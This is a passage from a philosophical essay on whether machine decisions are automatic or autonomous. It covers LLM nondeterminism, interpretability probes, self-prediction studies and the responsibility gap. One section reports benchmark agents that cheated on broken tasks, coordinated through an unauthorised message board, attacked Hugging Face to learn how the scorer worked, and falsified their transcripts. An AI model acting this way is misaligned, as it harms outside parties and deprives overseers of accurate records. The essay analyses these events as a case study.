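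Riedl's constraints quickly show the poet's limits. It succeeds about 2% of the time when an evaluator asks for a poem containing the word "moon", and less than once in 2,500 attempts when she asks for both "moon" and "harbour".

The Lovelace Test is the difficult case because the builder can explain how the machine produced the poem, but no one can explain why it drew "moon" rather than "spoon". If the builder had to explain that too, the machine would meet the test's third condition. It might still fail the second, depending on what it means for a machine to be able to repeat a process. The machine can draw 20 more words at any time, but it will almost certainly never write the same poem again. The test gives the right result if a full account of the procedure, including the draw, counts as an explanation.

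The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that excluding random devices would dismiss without argument the idea that randomness might be the best route to creativity. Turing recommended a random element for learning machines, and illustrated it with a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 finds the answer, 81, on the 31st try, while guessing at random takes 149 tries on average. But if there are many answers, and a long stretch at the start contains none, random guessing can be quicker.

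A search like this generates candidates at random and uses a separate check to select which to keep. A better machine poet might generate thousands of poems at random and keep only those that scan and make sense. Its builder still couldn't predict them, but anything good about them would come from the check, which she could explain. The encyclopedia's worry is therefore reasonable if it is about whether machines with random parts can be creative, but it doesn't support treating unpredictability itself as the sign of creativity.

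*Free Will* (2016), a commentary, notes that Lloyd and Aaronson both dismiss randomness very quickly as a source of freedom. This case therefore doesn't refute their proposals.

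## Applying the test to trained neural networks

A *language model* is a neural network that continues a text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents them as numbers. It combines these numbers with billions of learned numbers, called *weights*, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Engineers call the intermediate results of this calculation *activations*. A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

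The weights start at random values, and during training a learning rule gradually adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training examples. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, distinguishes this training phase from the later application phase, in which the system does its job. In her example, a program that classifies tumours might learn in training that one measurement of a cell's shape exceeds 0.15 only in malignant cases. She adds that the rules are rarely so simple. A deep network usually encodes them in an enormous number of weights, in a form that neither its users nor its programmers would understand.

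The design of a language model consists of a layout, a learning rule and some random starting weights. An engineer who knew only the design could predict almost nothing about what the trained model would write, but with the trained weights she could in principle calculate its next token exactly.

### Four ways to run a model

What counts as the internal state depends on how people run the model.

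| Case | Internal state | Where past experience is | Who can predict the next action exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model that always picks the likeliest token | Weights and the text so far | Training in the weights, this conversation in the text | Anyone who can run an exact copy |
| Frozen model that picks tokens at random, according to their probabilities | The same, plus the state of any random-number program | The same | Anyone who can run an exact copy and knows the random numbers |
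| Model with run-time learning | Current weights, the text so far and anything the learning rule stores | Mostly in the weights, which keep changing | Anyone with a copy made since the last change |
| Agent with a frozen model and written notes | Weights, the text so far and the notes | Training in the weights, earlier tasks in the notes | Anyone who can run an exact copy with the same notes |

The text so far could also count as input, but this makes no difference to the test, because the engineer knows both the state and the input.

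Even a frozen model can change its behaviour during a conversation. If a user shows it three invoices with the totals marked, it will often mark the total on a fourth. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The effect disappears when the user starts a new conversation, so whether it counts as learning depends on how long a change must last.

### Why the same question gets different answers

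A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured how much the answers vary. The company gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

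The differences come from rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

Thinking Machines Lab finds that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt because of changes in the *batch*, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. A busy server has larger batches, and its software may then add up the numbers in a different order. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens comes out ahead. Everything after that token may then be different too. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor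 finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the calculations that produce the model's text don't depend on which core finishes first. If a server handles exactly the same set of requests twice, it gives exactly the same results.

An engineer who predicted "Queens" every time would have been wrong in eight of the 1,000 runs. Under the test, those eight answers were shaped by experience and the other 992 were automatic, even though the same weights produced all of them and the model learned nothing between runs.

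A fair defense of the test is that the engineer is supposed to know the environment, which includes the other users' requests. With that information she could have predicted all 1,000 answers. But a customer of a commercial service can't see other users' requests, so her prediction may fail simply because the server was busier than before.

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version with an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 62% in the original trial. Different hardware or software versions can still affect the rounding, so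 an engineer who wants an exact copy should keep both the same.

Once she has such a copy, she can predict every token, so everything the frozen model writes at temperature zero is automatic under the test. But "automatic" is misleading if it suggests that the builders specified what the model would do. The model learned from examples that Feynman came from Queens; no programmer wrote that in as a rule. With its original random weights, the model would have produced gibberish.

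### Adding chance

Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 60%, "coffee" 30% and "water" 10%. At temperature 0 it always writes "tea", and at temperature 1 it picks each word with the probability given. Any temperature *T* above 0 raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

At temperature 1 the engineer's best prediction is "tea", and she will be wrong four times in ten. Under the test, those four decisions are autonomous because experience shaped them. But the model's training shaped "coffee" no more than "tea", since both probabilities come from the same weights. Setting the temperature to zero would make all the model's decisions automatic without changing anything it learned in training.

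The randomness usually comes from a pseudo-random generator. The software that LMSYS describes lets a user set the generator's starting value, or *seed*, for each request, which makes the output repeatable at any temperature. Whether the model counts as autonomous under the test can therefore depend on whether someone recorded the seed.

### Learning in use and keeping notes

The frozen spam filter described earlier blocked any message whose word scores added up to at least 3. Suppose a new version keeps learning by subtracting 0.2 from the score of each word in any message the user rescues from the spam folder. A message with "prize" (2.5) and "invoice" (1.2) scores 3.7, so the filter blocks it and the user rescues it. The next message with the same words scores 3.3, so the filter blocks it too, and the user rescues it again. The third scores 2.9, so the filter delivers it.

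As with the learning thermostat, an engineer can correctly predict this decision from the current scores, so it counts as automatic under the test, even though two rescues clearly changed the outcome.

A language model that learns at run time works in much the same way, except that each update may change billions of weights slightly. Test results from before release soon go out of date, as they do for weapons that learn in use.

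A *language-model agent* is a language model that carries out a task step by step using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some also keep notes. Suppose an agent that books travel has frozen weights and writes in a file, "The client missed the 6 a.m. flight. Book later ones." A month later it reads the file and books a flight at ten. The agent has learned from the outcome of an earlier decision, though its weights haven't changed. The lesson is stored in the file, so it is lost if someone deletes the file, and another agent with the same weights can use it if given the file.

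The engineer can read the agent's notes, just like the robot's chalk crosses, whether they count as internal state or as environment. If she can also run an exact copy of the agent, the test classes every booking as automatic. This is misleading, as it is with the spam filter, because the test gives the same result for an agent that learned to avoid early flights and one whose builders told it to.

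One advantage of notes over weights is that people can understand them. An engineer who reads that line can guess that the agent will avoid early flights without running it. She can't be certain, because a note may have no effect on the model's output, or an effect that doesn't match the note's wording.

### Copying a model and understanding it

An engineer can predict a network's output exactly by running a copy of the network, but this doesn't explain why the network produced it. To understand a decision, she needs a shorter way to predict it that also works in cases she hasn't tried.

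*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function *randomNum(max, min)*. The function returns a whole number from 2 to 11 when the code calls it with 10 and 2, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. It came back with names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", and mostly disappeared with "multiplier" and "offset".

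The model answered wrongly because of the functions' names. An engineer who knows this can predict the model's answers about functions that are new to it. If she had only run a copy of the model, she could have predicted all of these answers without noticing that the names mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading a model's activations helps with predictions like this. They gave another AI model a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter a particular behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools. One answers questions about activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. They didn't let the predictor run or alter the model under study, because it could then have done the experiment instead of predicting the result.

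None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone. Their output usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the ordinary-language tool's output made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases. Similar tools have worked well on models that researchers had specially trained to hide a quirk, where the quirk stands out as foreign to the conversation. It is unclear how well a perfect tool would do, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the model.

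### Reading decisions from activations

Researchers have had more success with *probes*, small programs that learn to predict one outcome from a network's activations. A probe's task is easier than a general tool's because the probe learns from many examples with known outcomes.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests, before the model had written any of it. Given one task the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the probe scores the first higher about 88% of the time. A predictor that uses only the length of the prompt does so 66% of the time. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) also used probes to predict several other behaviours in advance, including whether a model would decline to answer and whether it would break formatting instructions.

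DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the model's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A probe that combined activations from many tokens was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler linear probe. To check whether the better probe was solving the questions itself, the researchers trained another on random labels. It did no better than chance, which suggests that the successful probe was reading information already in the model.

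Some high scores look less impressive when compared with those of a simpler method. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics problems. It scored about 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple predictor based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.73, and the experiment was too small to show that the probe was really better.

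Probes can read some decisions much earlier than others. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. By altering the activations, they reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the task, and the model's written reasoning then often justified the new choice. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) examined mistakes in tool use. In one Qwen model, needless tool calls were almost impossible to predict at the end of the prompt, with a score of 0.08 out of 1, but the score rose to 0.68 by the end of the model's reasoning. Failures to use a needed tool were already fairly easy to predict at the end of the prompt.

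Predicting further ahead is harder. In ordinary text, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested whether probes could detect and warn of a model getting stuck in a loop. For a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of these loops but gave early warning of fewer than half. For two other models, they warned of most loops before they began.

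*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) comes closest to a short explanation. It compared prompts that differed only in one decisive word, and found that the decision to use a tool passes through a single *vector*, a list of numbers that works the same way across prompts. Adding the vector to the activations made the model call a tool when the prompt asked it to analyse something, and subtracting it stopped the model from calling one when the prompt asked it to carry something out. An engineer who understands this knows something general about the model that she wouldn't learn from a copy of it.

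A probe can fail to predict what a model will do even when the model's state completely determines it. If the Qwen model ran at temperature zero on a server with the rounding problem fixed, its state at the end of the prompt would determine whether it would make a needless tool call. Running a copy of the model would then show whether it makes the call, even though the probe couldn't predict it.

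The test therefore depends on what it means for an engineer to "work out" a decision. If she only has to run a copy of the system, all four kinds of system make automatic decisions, apart from any that depend on true randomness. If she has to understand why the model will make a decision, most of large models' decisions are currently autonomous. They would gradually become automatic as interpretability tools improved, even if the models stayed the same.

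### Whether a model can predict itself

A language model contains the weights that will produce its answer, so it might predict its own answers better than any outside observer could. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in training. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

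| What the models had to predict | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether hints or doubts would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own short answers better than the other model did, so the advantage wasn't simply due to one model being more capable. More data didn't remove it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the models failed to predict properties of longer answers, such as the mood of a film review they would write, and Llama had no advantage in predicting when it would give in to a user.

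Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by simulating themselves. If a model has to give the second letter of its next word after "Near the summits of Mount", it may first work out that it would write "Fuji" and then pick the "u". A film review is too long to work out in a single step, which would explain why the method fails for reviews.

If that is right, the model predicts itself by running a copy, and its success doesn't show that it understands why it gives those answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar criticism in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They accept that self-simulation would give a model access that outsiders lack, but argue that strong introspection also requires the model to represent its own states. They also re-examined other experiments in which models seemed to report facts about their activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only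 the input did as well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more positive about self-modelling, which it attributes to a model's access to its learned abstractions, but it agrees that these results don't show explicit awareness of how the model works.

Later studies have looked for the same advantage in other tasks, and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence as mixed. It reports that in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), models' judgments about sentences, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models did no better than chance at judging the temperature at which they had written a text. *Generalized Correctness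 Models* (2025) found that five families of models had no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers were correct.

These results don't directly contradict the original experiment. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, so a model could simulate its answer perfectly and still be unable to predict whether it was right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that a model's own explanation of an answer helped outsiders predict that model's behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer.

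Karvonen and colleagues came closer to repeating the original design. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This could be because the models were small, or because simulating two full responses and comparing them is too much to do in one step.

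In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied behaviour that matters more in practice, such as giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules. In one test, a model had to predict, for each of several subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They scored predictions by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with what the model did |
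| --- | --- |
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and larger models had no more self-knowledge than smaller ones. The models also tended to describe themselves too favourably.

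Self-prediction is harder still for a system that learns while in use, because the behaviour it has to predict keeps changing. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of another model's answers, which changed how it answered. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o then predicted its new answers 35% of the time and its old ones 22%, so its predictions had partly kept up. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

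After special training, models probably have an advantage in predicting their own short answers. To predict longer and more complicated behaviour, an engineer would currently do better to look at how similar models have behaved than to ask the model itself.

### Conduct that nobody foresaw

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

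Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. One agent turned the store into a message board by creating folders whose names contained messages. About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

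To foresee conduct like this, a developer has to make her prediction before the agents reach the relevant states. In this case, she would have needed to know that some tasks were broken, that the agents could see one another through the package store, and what they would then write. The engineer in the prediction test has a much easier job, because she knows an agent's weights, everything it has read so far and the latest messages on the board, and has to predict only its next action.

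Much of that information would have been useful even without an exact copy. METR reports that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents using the board were taking part in the attack. An observer who knew that an agent was active there that afternoon could have predicted that it was taking part, and would probably have been right. If she also had an exact copy of the agent and the random seed, she could have predicted its next command. Without the seed, she could have run the copy 100 times from the same point and counted how often it continued the attack.

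Predicting the whole incident would have been far harder. Each agent's messages became part of the other agents' environment, so the engineer would have needed copies of every agent, the package store and the outside systems the agents attacked. The order in which messages arrived could also have affected the outcome.

The agents' conduct had some precedent. Redwood Research, which had a staff member on the investigation, notes that according to a later OpenAI presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Someone who knew this could have expected more of the same without knowing anything about any agent's internal state. People can fail to foresee conduct because they overlooked a warning, as well as because the conduct was hard to predict.

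Under the test, each agent's next action is automatic if the engineer has an exact copy of the agent, its full state and the seed. The word "automatic" is misleading if it suggests that OpenAI's staff had decided what the agents would do. But the developers' failure to foresee the actions doesn't make them autonomous or prove that the agents had learned something. The agents' experience did shape their actions, since they used techniques and instructions from the board. Their messages and transcripts show this, and would be equally good evidence if someone at OpenAI had predicted everything that happened.

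Even the transcripts were sometimes inaccurate, because some agents worked out how to make them show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An engineer who used one of these transcripts to reconstruct an agent's state could get the state wrong and therefore mispredict the agent's next action.

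## Whether learning makes a decision the machine's own

Experience shaped what the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, but that doesn't settle whether the actions were their own in a sense that could matter for praise or blame. Philosophers disagree about whether learning can make the actions of something engineers built its own, and some doubt that it could even if the machine had a mind.

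### No agency without learning

Räz argues that nothing can be an agent unless it has learned. An agent has to control what it does, so the mechanism behind its actions must be its own, and he thinks it can acquire such a mechanism only by learning. He says that even people aren't born agents, but become agents by acting on the world and observing the effects.

He means a modest kind of agency, which doesn't require reasons, intentions or consciousness. His example is the network described earlier that learns to block an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. It uses *projective simulation*, a method Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas introduced in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011).

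The network's memory consists of *clips*, which are short pieces of remembered experience, such as seeing a right arrow or moving right. When the agent sees something, the matching clip becomes active and activates another clip at random. This can happen several times before the walk through memory reaches an action. Each link from clip *i* to clip *j* has a weight *h*, and the probability of following it is its share of the weights of all the links that leave *i*:

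*p(j | i) = h(i, j) / Σₖ h(i, k)*

After each round, the weights change by the rule

*h′ = h − γ(h − 1) + λ*

Here λ is the reward, which goes only to the links the agent has just used, and γ is a forgetting rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose there is no forgetting and a successful move earns a reward of 1. At first, the links from the right arrow to "move right" and "move left" both have a weight of 1, so the agent chooses each move half the time. If it moves right and blocks the attacker, the weights become 2 and 1, and its chance of moving right next time is two thirds. After 18 rewarded moves, the weights are 19 and 1, and the chance is 95%.

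The agent can also repeat its walk before it acts. In the original version, each link carries a tag that records whether the link led to a reward the last time it was used. If the walk reaches an action without a favourable tag, the agent can start again, up to a fixed number of times. With weights of 2 and 1, one retry raises its chance of moving right from two thirds to eight ninths.

Forgetting limits what the agent can achieve. If γ is 0.1, the weight cannot exceed 11, because at that value forgetting removes as much as a reward adds. The chance of a correct move therefore stays below about 92%. But forgetting helps when the world changes. In one simulation the arrows swapped meanings after 250 rounds, and the success rate of one version of the agent fell from over 90% to under 10%. Versions that forgot faster recovered sooner.

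### Why a history isn't enough

Räz compares this network with machines that he thinks clearly aren't agents. One has the correct responses wired in, so it blocks every attack until the arrows swap meanings, then blocks none. Another always moves at random and succeeds half the time. Neither has a mechanism of its own, because the designers fixed the first machine's moves and the second's are left to chance.

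Another machine tries one response to each arrow, keeps it if it earns a reward, and otherwise switches the next time that arrow appears. It handles the swap at least as well as the network does, and its behavior depends on its history. Räz still denies that it has even rudimentary agency, because its designers specified how it responds to every possible history. He concludes that agency requires the mechanism itself to be able to change as the machine interacts with its environment.

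This line is hard to draw. The switching machine learns in the broad sense, because the results of its earlier moves have a lasting effect on it. The network's designers also fixed a rule that gives the probability of its next move after every possible history. In principle, someone could list those probabilities in a table, which would make the network look like the "database" to which Räz compares the switching machine.

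His better argument is about how much the designers had to know. In another task, a robot must find a star in a maze of 54 cells. If any cell could be a wall, there would be 2⁵⁴ possible layouts, or about 18 million billion, too many for designers to store a route through each. The learning agent starts with no preference for any direction and needs several hundred steps to find the star. After training, it needs about 15, one more than the shortest route.

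Because the reward comes only at the star, the agent has to work out which of its earlier moves helped. Each link it uses starts to "glow", and in the best-performing version the glow fades by 7% a step. When the agent reaches the star, each link gets a share of the reward in proportion to its remaining glow, so a move made ten steps earlier than another gets about half as much credit. The agent uses this rule, which the designers supplied, to learn a route that they didn't.

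Räz admits that the designers still control a lot, including the learning rule and the links, and suggests letting the machine determine more of the structure. In one test, each arrow pointed in one of four directions but had a colour that never appeared again. The basic network never did better than the 25% expected from guessing, because it treated every arrow as new. A version that could add clips for general categories, such as "left arrow of any colour", learned to respond correctly, though its designers had still specified colour and direction as the categories to consider.

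On this view, agency also depends on the surroundings. If the arrows change meaning every 250 rounds, a machine that takes 300 rounds to produce one response can never learn anything in time to use it. Räz concludes that the machine can't act in that world, although it might in one that changes more slowly. This seems odd if agency belongs to the machine alone, but less odd if agency is like fitness for a job, which depends on the job as well as the worker.

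### What chance contributes

The untrained agent tries moves at random, which is how it discovers the ones that earn rewards. Briegel gives chance a larger role in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011). When the agent recalls an episode, random variations can produce episodes that never happened, and the agent can try these out in memory before acting. He thinks this loosens the agent's ties to its past and its environment. But he calls the process conservative, because it only varies what the agent has actually experienced.

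*A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018) uses the model to argue that free agency can develop and thrive in a world where the past doesn't settle the future. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen's replay argument is a well-known objection. If we rewound the world to the moment before the trained agent moves and let it run again 100 times, the agent would move right in about 95 runs and left in about five. Nothing about the agent would explain why any particular run turned out as it did, so the move looks like luck.

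Räz reports that Briegel and Müller count the model as an agent because the memory that produces its behaviour is rooted in its own learning history. This is a good reason to credit the agent with the 95%, since an untrained agent would have moved right only half the time. The learning history doesn't explain why the other five runs differed from the 95, but learning still seems to do more than chance does to make the behaviour the agent's own.

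Räz takes no position on indeterminism. If a pseudo-random program made the agent's choices, every move would be automatic under the prediction test, but on Räz's account the agent would have just as good a claim to own those choices.

An outside observer can't see this kind of ownership in a single decision. *Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (2013) explains that an observer can describe the agent by the probability of each action after each input, but that a complete description also includes the state of the agent's memory and how experience changes that memory. A machine whose builders had fixed the odds at 95% would fit the first description equally well until the arrows changed meaning.

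### Robots as manipulated agents

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, agree that an agent's history matters, but they think a robot's history counts against its being responsible. Critics of robot responsibility usually name some capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or moral understanding, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä grant robots all these capacities for the sake of argument, but contend that the way robots got the capacities might still prevent them from being responsible.

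They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values with Ann's. Afterwards, Beth loves her work, and whenever she reflects on her values she endorses them, just as Ann does. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

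Mele calls a value *compelled* if the agent can't get rid of it, or even choose to bring about conditions in which she could, and didn't arrange this herself. He thinks a value can be compelled even if the agent, unlike Beth before she was brainwashed, had no earlier values to override. His example is a devil who creates someone with values she can never give up. A new robot has no earlier values either, and Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in the same position as the person the devil creates.

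In Hakli and Mäkelä's view, learning doesn't make a robot's decisions its own. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn. In *reinforcement learning*, where a machine learns from rewards, the objective is a reward function that its programmers wrote. This function guides everything the robot learns, and the robot apparently can't get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that such a robot may behave in ways its designers couldn't predict, but they don't think this unpredictability makes it responsible for actions that stem from that objective.

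*The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020) describes Bringsjord's argument that a robot in his laboratory, which could hold or drop a ball representing the Earth, did only what people had programmed it to do. John Sullins replied that culture and education program people too, so by this reasoning we wouldn't be moral agents either. Simon defends Bringsjord, arguing that parents don't choose each of a child's genes, while programmers determine everything a robot can do. That is plausible for Bringsjord's robot, but programmers don't choose the weights of a trained network.

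Hakli and Mäkelä's more careful reply is that the kind of influence matters, not whether outside influences determine a character. But they also follow Mele in saying that the source of compulsion needn't be an agent, which makes it hard to exempt people. A baby dislikes pain and wants food before she has any control over her mental life. She can't choose to stop, and these drives guide much of what she learns. If a built-in reward undermines a robot's autonomy, it is unclear why these drives don't undermine hers.

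They could answer that people can revise their values as they grow up. They describe a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, is troubled by what he has done, and ends up a peace activist. It is doubtful that any robot could do the same, but this answer makes the argument depend on whether a robot can change its values rather than on the fact that someone engineered them. Their argument would be much harder to apply to a robot that could revise its objectives as thoroughly as the mercenary did.

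*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that built-in goals don't prevent a machine's actions from being its own. On this account, an agent's actions are authentic if they relate to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. Every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, nature, but an agent also develops new goals while pursuing those. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to get food by cracking things open with a stone may then try to crack open any object it finds.

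### Who chose the lessons

Engineers choose a machine's initial goals, its learning rule and often its training data, so it matters whether they can use the rule and data to determine what it will learn.

The delivery robot Ada, for example, came to prefer the left-hand lift when three trips gave that lift a value of 0.625. An engineer could have typed in that value at the factory. She could also have calculated that Ada would learn it if the lift was prompt, late and prompt again, and arranged for that to happen.

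| How Ada got her value of 0.625 | Did she learn it? | Is it her own, for Räz? | Is it her own, for Hakli and Mäkelä? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer typed it in | No | No | No |
| An engineer arranged the trips to produce it | Yes | Doubtful, since the result was up to the engineer | No |
| Ordinary trips produced it | Yes | To a small degree | No, since programmers chose what counts as a reward |

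So learning alone can't make the preference Ada's own, because the engineer who arranged the trips controlled the result as completely as the one who typed in the number. Räz credits a trained machine with its behaviour because its probabilities are neither random nor up to its designers. When the designers arrange the lessons, the probabilities are up to them. That result is consistent with his thesis, which is only that learning is necessary for agency. But to say when learning is enough, we have to ask how far the engineers determined in advance what the machine would learn.

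That makes ownership a matter of degree. When a user moves messages out of the spam folder, the filter's makers have decided how much each correction counts, but not which messages she will move. Developers of language models choose many of the training examples and reward particular kinds of answer, so they have a strong claim to have produced a model's polite refusals. The same model may also have a habit that they neither wanted nor noticed, and they have a much weaker claim to have produced that.

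Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil raised a similar doubt about chatbots. Chatbots learn from people, but their makers still prescribe what they should learn and how. In 2024 van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language-model systems weren't yet agents. One of their examples was Coscientist, a system that could search the web, write code and run equipment in a chemistry laboratory. It returned to its initial state after each experiment, so it had no history of its own.

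Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil were more impressed by the characters in Smallville, a simulated town in which language models controlled each inhabitant and kept a record of what happened to it. One character planned a Valentine's party, and several others who were invited changed their plans for that day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters could arguably be called genuine agents within the simulation. They proposed combining this kind of memory with Coscientist's access to the real world and an ability to learn new uses for its tools. The travel-booking agent that keeps notes on missed flights partly fits this proposal, although those notes are not new goals.

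They also expect agents to be only partly predictable. The owner of a cat that likes pushing things off tables moves her mugs because she can predict the range of its behaviour from what she knows about cats and this cat's past. She can't predict exactly what it will do tonight, because she doesn't know everything it has experienced. An engineer who read an artificial agent's complete state could predict its behaviour, but the agent's history would still be its own.

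### Who is responsible for what a machine learned

Even if a learned decision isn't fully the machine's own, it may not seem to be anybody else's. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does because they can control and foresee it. He thought that neither can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns in use will behave, so it would be unfair to blame them. The machine can't be blamed either, and he didn't think it realistic to stop using such machines.

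This argument concerns what the manufacturer can predict before the sale, while the prediction test concerns what can be predicted from the machine's current internal state. An engineer who opens the learning thermostat on Thursday can predict what it will do that evening, but the manufacturer sold it before anyone had touched the dial. The thermostat's decision can therefore be automatic under the test even though its maker couldn't have foreseen it. Whether a decision is called "automatic" or "autonomous" doesn't determine whether it creates Matthias's responsibility gap.

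A manufacturer can also sometimes foresee the kind of outcome without foreseeing the particular case. The makers of the spam filter don't know which words a user will train it to treat as safe. But they know that each rescue lowers the scores, so someone who keeps rescuing messages about prizes will eventually receive a fraudulent one. They could set a limit below which the scores can't fall. If they don't, being unable to predict the particular message is a weak excuse.

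Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf drew a similar conclusion in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008). They imagined agents controlled by tables, some of which the agents could rewrite. They held that a designer bears full responsibility for an agent with a fixed table, and still has strong moral responsibility for one that can learn and rewrite its whole table. This seems right at least for the decision to release such an agent, because the designer knows that it will change.

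Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp probably deny the responsibility gap most directly, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, it may be nobody's fault, as with some accidents, and then no blame is missing. Otherwise, someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator who allowed an unacceptable risk. They think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine's control over what it does falls short of what would make its risks acceptable.

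This is persuasive, because there is a gap in responsibility only if blame is appropriate for a harm and nobody deserves it. When fifty people are each slightly careless, their shares of blame can seem too small for the harm they cause together, but this can also happen with a bridge or a medicine and has nothing to do with learning. Compensation is a separate matter, since courts can make a company pay for damage without proof that anyone was at fault, as they often do with defective products.

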